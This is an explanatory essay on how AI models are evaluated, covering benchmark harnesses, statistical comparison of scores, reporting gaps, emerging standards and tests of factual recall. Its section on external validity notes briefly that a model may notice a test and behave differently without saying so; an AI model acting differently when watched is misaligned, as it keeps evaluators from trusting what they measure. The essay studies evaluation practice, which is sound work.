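Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 show how much a comparison between models can depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with a harness called Terminus-2. OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 57.5% with the same harness but 64.7% with OpenAI's own, which reduces Claude's lead from 7.9 percentage points to 0.7.

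The larger gap matters to a company that has built its own software around something like Terminus-2 and is choosing a model for it. A company choosing between finished products would learn more from the smaller gap. Eliciting a model's best performance also matters for safety testing, because a model that fails with an unsuitable prompt may still have a dangerous ability that a determined user could bring out.

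A shared harness can still favor one model, since its developer may have trained it to use similar tools. Best elicitation depends on the tester's effort, and a developer may spend much longer on its own model than on a rival's. Testers who keep adjusting a prompt to raise the score on the test items may also end up with one that works only on those items. They can reduce these problems by adjusting prompts on separate items and giving each model the same amount of effort.

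### When developers change the setup

Developers also change conditions between their own releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from SWE-bench Verified, and its author also wrote OpenAI's critique of that benchmark. According to the post, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool and tested it on 489 of the 500 tasks. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the tool and turned reasoning off. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, up from 5 for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI used 477 tasks. The post concludes that only two older Claude models have comparable SWE-bench scores in Anthropic's table of results for Opus 4.6.

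The sources support the main examples. Anthropic's system cards confirm the settings for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* states that its tests use a fixed set of 477 tasks, and Epoch gives the same figure of 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

However, some of these changes probably made little difference. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% without reasoning and 80.6% with it. Averaging more runs makes a score steadier but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. The missing tasks could matter more. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks could score from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, depending on the other 23. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks and estimates that this changes GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 point, though omitting OpenAI's 23 may have a different effect. It is therefore fair to call the top three scores in Anthropic's table (80.9%, 80.8% and 80.0%) "not comparable", but the phrase is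 too strong for two models 20 points apart.

The post's AIME example involves a larger change. For o1, OpenAI reported the most common answer among 64 attempts, and for o3 the most common among 8. By GPT-5, it had apparently stopped using the most common answer and was letting the model use tools. A reader who plots these results on one line can't tell how much of the rise came from improvements in the model.

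### How large a gap has to be

Even under the same protocol, a different set of 500 items would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the size of this chance variation. For a model that answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n].

Suppose Model A scores 80% on 500 items and Model B scores 83%. Their standard errors are 1.79 and 1.68 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.79² + 1.68²), or 2.45 points. The 3-point gap is then about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that B is better.

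But the results are not independent, because both models answered the same items. Hard items tend to defeat both, and easy ones tend to defeat neither. A paired comparison looks only at the items on which the models disagree. Suppose there are 35 of these, and B alone is right on 25 while A alone is right on 10. B's net gain is 15 items, or the same 3 points. The standard error of the gap is now

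√(35 − 15²/500) / 500 = 1.18 points

so the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of the 35 disagreements, and a split as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen between 1% and 2% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for B.

If A's failures were independent of B's, the models would disagree on about 151 items, split 83 to 68. B's net gain would still be 15 items, but the paired calculation would again give only 1.2 standard errors. The first method goes wrong because it assumes far more disagreement than there was. The paired calculation requires each model's result on each item, so it can't be done from published percentages.

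Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Suppose a tester runs 89 tasks five times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.6. The 445 attempts then provide only as much information as 445 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 131, independent attempts. If the tester treats all 445 as independent, the calculated standard error will be roughly half its true size.

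*Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, another LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbors in the ranking were too close to separate, as were 23% of all 325 possible pairs. The post calls these pairs "statistically equivalent", which is too strong, because the agents may well differ in ways that 89 tasks are too few to reveal. Adding new tasks would help more than repeating the same ones, which would help only a little.

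These calculations account for chance but not for differences in protocol. If one model had more memory or a better harness, a larger benchmark would only measure that unfair advantage more precisely.

### What evaluators report

To correct for such differences, a reader has to know the test conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines published results with descriptions of the tests behind them, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.

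The records may make reporting look worse than it is, because some come from leaderboards, which may omit settings that developers describe in their system cards. But most readers see only the leaderboard, so the omission still affects them.

Independent checks are also rare. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. The researchers could compare the same measure across several organizations in 181 cases, and in 51.9% of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That figure may not hold for benchmark results in general, because evaluators may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result. The fixed threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce a gap that large on a small benchmark.

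Every Eval Ever, a shared format for recording results, supplies much of the data. According to IBM Research, each record has four parts: who produced the result and how, which model was tested and how the tester accessed it, the settings used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors can leave fields blank, which keeps old results usable and makes the gaps visible. When two results conflict, the database keeps both.

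A record can also include the model's answer to every item, which a paired comparison requires. The project's team also reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard and mostly got scores close to the official ones. Where the scores differed, the team traced the mismatch to faults in procedure.

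## Why no common standard has settled

Records like these can show that two evaluators ran a test differently, but not which one ran it well. People who want to settle that usually call for a common standard, which can mean a shared procedure, a shared test or a shared pass mark. School exams have all three, since the exam board sets rules for timing and marking, every pupil sits the same paper, and a certain mark earns the certificate. In AI, public bodies have made the most progress on procedure. Evaluators can choose from hundreds of tests, but no single test is required of every developer, and governments have publicly set almost no pass marks.

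### Shared procedures

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs the test and scores the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments by 31 March, including on which practices were already established and which were only emerging. Princeton researchers submitted their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST does not seem to have finished the guide, since other institutes were still citing the initial draft in July.

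One of those citations is in the *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define the construct much as Bean and colleagues recommend. The guidance then covers choosing an existing benchmark, setting up the protocol and checking the logs for errors.

The guidance covers only automated tests, and leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of AI agents and studies of "uplift", which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with, say, an internet search. An evaluator testing whether a model reasoned or remembered will learn from it to define reasoning and to watch for contamination. The guidance doesn't explain how to write questions that separate reasoning from recall, or what to conclude from a score of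 80%.

There may not yet be enough agreement to fill those gaps. Keller, Steed and Bergman work at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which wrote AI 800-2. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, they observe that few guidelines exist for building rigorous benchmarks, and they list open questions, including how to establish construct validity and how far results on one task carry over to another.

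NIST has since taken up some of the missing subjects. Its AI 800-3 tested a family of statistical models on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that the statistical models often estimated the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November with guidance on uplift. It is also a first draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

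Evaluators who follow the same advice can still produce scores that are hard to compare. The network recommends that anyone who adjusts prompts do so on 70–80% of the items and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. On a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items for scoring. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard error is then 3.3 to 4 points, compared with 1.8 on the full set. The evaluator's score is therefore noisier than that of a developer who runs all 500 items, and it comes from a different set of questions. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more than the share, but each evaluator still has to choose that number.

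The network's members have deliberately left other choices open. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports agreement that evaluations need clear objectives, that others should be able to repeat them and that reports should state how uncertain the results are. Members didn't agree on how flexible a report template should be, because evaluations differ so much. They also left open how much to publish. Full details let others repeat a test, but can spread dangerous methods or put test items into future training data. Canada's institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding such sensitive material, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST (2026) described the network's consensus as "preliminary".

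The European Union has gone further and written requirements into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is correct for the test itself and does not come from a fault in the method, such as using a hosting company that ignores the reasoning setting. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if another evaluator who repeats the work gets the same answer.

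A score can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Anyone who ran the old Evaluation Harness on LLaMA-65B would have got the same low MMLU score. The result was reproducible, but it did not reliably predict how the model would do when asked to write out its answer.

External validity is the hardest to demonstrate. A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and the network points out that a model can notice this without mentioning it. Researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this. The EU requires evaluations to have external validity, but evaluators must work out for themselves how to prove it.

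### Shared tests and pass marks

Developers share some tests by habit. Most report a score on GPQA Diamond, for example, but they can drop it when it saturates. Governments have recently begun to supply tests too. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a program that grades models on questions their developers have not seen. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The first subjects will be quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark through a partnership with the US center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*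 (2026).

A single grader with hidden questions removes several of the problems described in the last section, because every model is tested under the same protocol and no developer can practise on the items. But hidden tests are harder to correct, so defects like those in Terminal-Bench 2.0 could last much longer in a test that few people are allowed to read. The tests also cover fairly narrow subjects. A government that wanted an official test of "reasoning" would first have to pick one of the competing definitions.

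The closest thing to an official pass mark is secret. A US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The government then asks participating developers for early access to any model above the threshold, for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive it. Crossing the threshold means that a model is capable enough for the government to want a closer look, not that it has failed. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing the document or its metrics.

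The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets this standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models first. Taylor, who founded CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026).

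Keeping the tasks secret makes sense, because a public set of hacking problems would soon end up in training data and might help attackers. These reasons apply less to the method for choosing the threshold. The agencies could explain what a model above the threshold can do that a model below it can't, and still keep every task classified.

### How the word misleads

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that calling an evaluation a "standard" gives it unearned authority. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognized professional body. In most industries, people first agree on what a product must do, and an evaluation then checks whether it does so. In AI, someone releases a test before people have agreed on the requirements, and a good score on it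 substitutes for that agreement.

One example is GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam. The legal profession uses the exam to assess people, alongside years of study and supervised work. A language model can pass without that training, and GPT-4's result made headlines even though practising law involves much more than the exam.

Abdu and Jacobs are most concerned about who gains authority. When a company writes its own tests of child safety or election misinformation, it can appear to be an expert on those subjects, even though people who work on child protection may have had no part in writing them. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told US senators that testing AI was in its infancy compared with testing cars and planes, and called for more funding of measurement. In their reading, the comparison makes evaluation look like the natural way to govern AI and puts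 off regulation until technical experts, many of them in industry, have improved the tests.

Amodei's claim is largely correct, though it may serve Anthropic's interests. Keller and colleagues, who work in government, similarly write that many evaluators don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. The criticism applies better to companies' safety claims than to NIST's guidance, which is a voluntary draft, or the network's, which lists the subjects it leaves out.

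Abdu and Jacobs also don't think that more formal standards would solve the problem. Companies have long tried to influence standards bodies, sometimes by backing complicated rules that keep smaller rivals out. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to make sure that agreement on goals comes before the tests, and that the people AI systems affect have a say in both.

### Why agreement is slow

Part of the difficulty is that evaluators want different things. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), Burden and colleagues divide the field into six research traditions:

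- Benchmarking compares models on fixed tasks.
- "Evals" research looks for dangerous abilities and behavior, often before a model's release.
- Construct-oriented research uses methods from psychology to measure underlying abilities.
- Exploratory research probes models for unexpected strengths and failures.
- Real-world impact research studies what happens when people use a system.
- Test, evaluation, verification and validation, which comes from engineering, checks whether a system meets its specifications.

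These aims call for different protocols. Suppose a developer has built an AI mathematics tutor. A benchmark researcher would give the tutor and its rivals the same prompts. Someone looking for dangerous behavior would keep changing the prompt until the tutor did something harmful. An impact researcher would give the tutor to one group of pupils but not another and compare their exam results months later. A rule that prompts must stay fixed would help the benchmark researcher, prevent a thorough search for dangerous behavior and hardly matter to the impact researcher.

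Developers also choose which results to publish, and they can gain from this choice without cheating on any test. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of one compares them on ten benchmarks of 500 items each. If both models answer about 80% of items correctly and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores on each benchmark has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the developer publishes only the three comparisons that most favor its model, that model will appear to lead by 2.7 points on average. The published scores would be accurate, and an outside evaluator who repeated the tests on the same items would probably confirm them, so a reader would need the other seven results to see the problem.

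Developers don't always gain from confusion, though. A company with a strong model benefits if customers can compare it fairly with others, and its rivals have a strong incentive to expose a misleading score. Developers also have the computing power and knowledge of their own models that good elicitation requires. But the company that would pay for a more careful test is often the one whose score would fall, so goodwill is a weak basis for a common standard. One remedy is preregistration, which here means publishing the list of benchmarks before running any of them. The network considers this good practice.

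Most outside evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read the replies. They can't search its training data for the test items, which makes it hard to tell whether the model recalled an answer. They often can't turn off the safeguards that make a model refuse, so a low score on a chemistry test may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Many also can't afford to repeat expensive tests. Outsiders would therefore find it nearly impossible to enforce a standard that required evidence on contamination, even though developers could easily apply it.

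Standards also take time to set, because standards bodies have to hear objections and reach agreement. By the end of that process, models may have improved so much that a benchmark chosen at the start no longer separates the leading ones. In the eight months after NIST released its draft guide, the leading models went from failing most of FrontierMath to solving nearly all of it, while the guide apparently remained a draft.

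### Whether to standardize now

Weidinger and colleagues believe the field can mature as other safety fields did, and they draw lessons from transport, aerospace and medicine. They want measures that relate to real-world performance, and they expect evaluators to keep revising them. They also call for institutions and shared norms, because a good method is of little use unless someone is responsible for applying it. On this view, NIST's draft and the network's guidance are a reasonable start, but both concentrate on automated benchmarks, which Weidinger and colleagues consider the least informative tests of real-world performance.

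The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is more sympathetic to benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are broken "but not unfixable". Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and suit large companies. But he thinks they have driven much of the progress in machine learning, and he wants to know why they worked so well. He makes the case in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title.

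He answers that models' rankings, unlike their scores, carry over from one test to another. The main evidence comes from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually did better on other image collections too, even when their accuracy there was quite different. Researchers then built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

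If that held for language models, it would answer many of the complaints about inconsistent scores, because a buyer who wants the better of two models needs only the ranking. Some evidence points that way. Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised the scores but barely changed the order of the models. But on MMLU, changing the test program alone reversed the order of LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B.

Hardt gives reasons to expect less stable rankings now. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same data, whereas nobody outside the companies knows what data a language model was trained on. A weaker model can rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model further on the same practice material before testing. This would make the models equally familiar with a type of question, but a model that had memorized the test items would keep its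 advantage. Outsiders also can't retrain many commercial models, and a customer may care more about the model as sold than about what it could do after extra training.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, which Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose Model A beats Model B on three tasks out of five, and an evaluator ranks the models by their average position. A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6, so A is first. The evaluator then adds Model C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins and places between B and A on the other two. A's average position worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so adding C moves B into first place, even though C is the weakest of the three with an average of 2.6. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but tasks with widely spread scores would then affect the result more than tasks on which all the models score about the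 same.

The third difficulty is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Evaluators can use other models as judges and correct the judges' bias with a sample of human grades. But Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would, for example from 500 to 1,000.

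Hardt's distinction between rankings and scores also matters for pass marks. Models can keep the same ranking when the test changes, but a pass mark such as 70% depends on the score itself. If a different harness or memory limit can raise a model's score by several points, a pass mark means little unless the rule also fixes the test and the procedure. It therefore makes some sense that AI standards have dealt with procedure first and pass marks last.

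Others worry that setting standards early would lock in poor measures. Abdu and Jacobs draw on scholarship describing standards as very hard to change once people rely on them. If a regulator had made GSM8K the official test of mathematical reasoning in 2021, developers would have had a legal reason to keep training for grade-school word problems long after models had mastered them. An official definition of reasoning could do similar harm by ending a scientific dispute that evidence might still help settle.

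This risk is much greater for tests than for procedures. A rule that evaluators must report their prompts, tools and number of attempts will still be useful after today's benchmarks fall out of use. Waiting also has drawbacks, since companies and governments already base decisions on existing scores. A standard could instead include rules for replacing a test. Evaluators would run the old and new versions on the same models for a time, so that readers could tell how much of a drop in scores came from harder questions. The network already recommends numbering each version of an evaluation, which would let readers see which version produced a score.

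## Testing recall of facts without sources

Tests of factual recall are easier to standardize than tests of reasoning. Evaluators disagree about what reasoning is, but they can check whether a model remembers a fact by asking for it. In a free-recall test, the model has no search tool, documents or answer options, so a correct answer must come from its parametric knowledge or a guess.

### Building a free-recall test

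A typical question in SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions from Google researchers, is which university awarded David Hibbett a Bachelor of Arts degree. The reference answer is the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The model can answer by recalling one fact, without combining several. The answer is short, which makes it easy to grade, and it won't change, so evaluators can reuse the question for years.

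*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revises SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Many of those questions were nearly the same. For example, 119 were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that had learned one list of dates could gain almost 3% of the marks. The researchers kept one question per source page, removed other near-duplicates, balanced the topics and dropped questions on which sources disagreed.

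They also favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all gotten wrong. This keeps the test hard but can disadvantage some models. GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The filter may explain part of these differences, since a question that one Claude model got wrong is probably harder than average for the next. It can't explain all of them, because Gemini scores barely changed even though the filter also used a Gemini model.

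*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, which avoids this problem. To select hard questions, its designers tested five open-weight models that they did not plan to rank and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. The 2,104 questions reflect what people search for, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which most developers probably use for training, so a wrong answer is unlikely to mean that the fact was missing from the model's training data.

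In both tests, an LLM judge compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. FACTS Parametric adds a fourth label for replies that the judge can't classify. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. A reply that lists several possible pairs of names without choosing one counts as not attempted. A reply that names one child as James, even tentatively, counts as incorrect.

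Numeric answers need their own grading rule. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served worldwide in 2019 is 8,282. The original rules marked 8,333 wrong, but the new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions, with no change in the model's recall.

A recall test that accepts only one answer per question also fails to show whether a model can recall other documented answers. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test from 1,094 questions on which reputable sources disagree. For example, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. An ordinary recall test would give full credit for the expected date and none for the other. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both documented answers to 52.4% of the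 questions and only one of them to 45.3%. Giving only one answer doesn't prove that a model can't recall the other, because it may leave out the answer with less support.

These tests measure recall only when models can't use search tools. With a search engine, a model can find a page that contains the answer and read it. When Haas and colleagues allowed tools, scores on SimpleQA Verified were nearly perfect.

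Searching well is a different ability from recalling facts, and the FACTS project tests it with a separate set of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on FACTS Parametric but 13th of 15 models on the search questions. The drop probably exaggerates the difference between the two abilities, because the designers had removed search questions that various Gemini models could already answer.

### Recall and recognition

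Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU also test knowledge, but the correct answer is on the page and the model only has to recognize it. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It will score

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

An evaluator can correct a multiple-choice score for guessing. If s is the score and each question has m options, the share of answers the model recalls is (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m). For a score of 55% on four-option questions, this is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 40%.

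The correction works only if the guesses are random, and they seldom are. If a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question, it scores 70%, and the formula puts its knowledge at 60%. The options alone can also give the answer away. If three are round numbers and the fourth is 8,282, a test-taker might pick the fourth without reading the question.

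Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that models can recognize facts they fail to recall. They tested models on facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They asked about each fact in the order of the source text (where did Oasis play first?) and in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). When the models had to produce the answer, 12 of 13 did worse on the reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. When the models were given answer options, the reversed questions were no harder for any of them and were easier for nine.

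The models had evidently learned the link between the band and the club, but could not always use it in both directions. A multiple-choice test would not have revealed this weakness, which matters to users who ask open questions.

### Scoring the questions a model declines

A free-recall test lets a model say that it doesn't know, so the evaluator has to decide what that reply is worth. Suppose a test has N questions, of which a model answers c correctly and w wrongly and declines the rest. Four measures are common:

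- Accuracy is c / N.
- Accuracy on attempted questions is c / (c + w).
- The harmonic mean of those two, which both Google benchmarks report as the F1 score, is 2c / (N + c + w). It is low if either of the two is low.
- The guess rate is w / (N − c), the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Here are the results for two models on 1,000 questions:

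| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 450 |
| Wrong | 300 | 55 |
| Declined | 200 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Guess rate | 60% | 10% |

Which model leads can depend on how declined questions are scored. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 57.0% and GPT-5 had 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, which put GPT-5 ahead, by 59.7 to 57.6, on the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions.

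None of these measures is enough on its own. A model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 999 has perfect accuracy on attempted questions. A program that declines everything has a guess rate of zero. The name "guess rate" can also mislead, because a wrong answer may not be a guess. The model may have learned a false statement from its training data and repeat it without any sign of doubt.

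The measures also reward different behavior. Guessing can only raise accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy alone should train a model never to decline. A guess raises the harmonic mean if its chance of being right is more than half the mean's current value. For Model B that threshold is 30%, so many guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right would still raise the mean.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, discourages such guesses with a net score, 100 × (c − w) / N. A guess raises the expected score only if p is above one half. Model A scores 20 and Model B scores 39.5. The formula penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. That may be about right for someone settling a bet, but a nurse checking a dose would want a much larger penalty.

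### Results on AA-Omniscience

The first version of AA-Omniscience, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, so how many questions it declines depends partly on how well it follows instructions.

The judge can also label an answer partly correct. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8, and a reply of 25 is partly correct. A partly correct answer has the same effect as declining on all three measures. It earns no credit towards accuracy, but it doesn't lower the net score or count as a wrong answer in the guess rate (which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate").

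At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had guess rates of 81% and 64%.

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell as a result. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the new total as 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 led in early December at three effort settings:

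| Claude Fable 5.2 | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort | 79% | 67 |
| Extra-high effort | 78% | 65 |
| High effort | 77% | 64 |

The highest accuracy has doubled in about a year, on a harder set of questions. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the increase, because across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

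The leading model, Fable 5.2, often guesses. At maximum effort, it was right on 79% of the questions and had a net score of 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12%, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had guess rates of only 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Fable 5.2 still had the best net score because it answered so many questions correctly.

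In Artificial Analysis' standings for the first version of *AA-Omniscience*, two very small models ranked first and third for the lowest guess rate, MiniCPM5-1B with 1% and LFM3-1.7B with 8%. Small models can do well on this measure by declining most of what they don't know, even if they know very little. A low guess rate also doesn't guarantee few wrong answers. A model that gets 200 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on 10% of the rest gives 80 wrong answers, while one that gets 900 right and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 60.

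Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index, but doesn't use the net score. Instead, accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the guess rate counts for 5%. A program that declined every question would therefore earn 5 of the 15 available points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

### Facts a model stores but cannot retrieve

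A model that knows the facts can still score low on a recall test if it declines to answer. Of all the questions in SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% and answered 19.2% correctly, while GPT-5 declined 5.4% and answered 50.9% correctly. On the questions they attempted, their accuracy was almost equal, at 54.1% for Claude and 53.8% for GPT-5. Claude would surely have got some of the other questions right if it had tried, so part of the gap in overall scores comes from how often each model chose to answer.

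A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark, released in February 2026, to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. The benchmark covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. The researchers collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the original passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question in its place, with reasoning turned off. It tries each task eight times. The researchers count the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable replies are right on at least one of the two tasks.

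A fact must pass a stricter test to count as known. The model answers four questions without the passage, two in the original order and two in reverse, and more than half of its replies to each question must be right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark. Without reasoning, however, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23% as model size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The larger models still failed to recall many of the facts they had stored.

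The difference between storing a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. The model had stored most of the rare facts in this experiment, although other researchers had usually attributed such errors to models lacking room for them.

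The scoring rules account for part of the gap between storage and recall. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each question about a fact, and its results were independent, it would pass at least one of two questions 96% of the time but all of four questions only 41% of the time. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5 also failed on about 17% of its stored facts when the questions followed the original order, which suggests that the recall problem is real.

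The 95% to 98% figure may also be somewhat high. A passage about Oasis narrows down the possible answers, so a model could sometimes work out the missing words without having stored the fact, although the researchers tried to choose details that nobody could guess from the passage. Their result applies only to Wikipedia, which models probably learn better than most other sources.

### What reasoning adds to recall

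With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall only 11% to 12% of the WikiProfile facts. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored. If reasoning mainly helped models work out answers or guess better, they would probably have recovered more of the second group.

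In March 2026, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, with k up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. With 100 attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses, especially if the question asks for a year, but reasoning also improved accuracy on a single attempt.

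Some questions in SimpleQA Verified have to be broken into parts, such as one about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife. The researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more on these questions than on simple ones. However, only about a tenth of the questions were of this kind, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The researchers proposed two other mechanisms. The first is extra computation, which would explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash gained from a trace that only repeated "Let me think." To check whether reasoning mode alone caused the gain, they also tested the model in that mode with the sentence written only once. The longer filler gave better results, so the added length must have helped. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank, and it never matched the benefit of a real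 trace.

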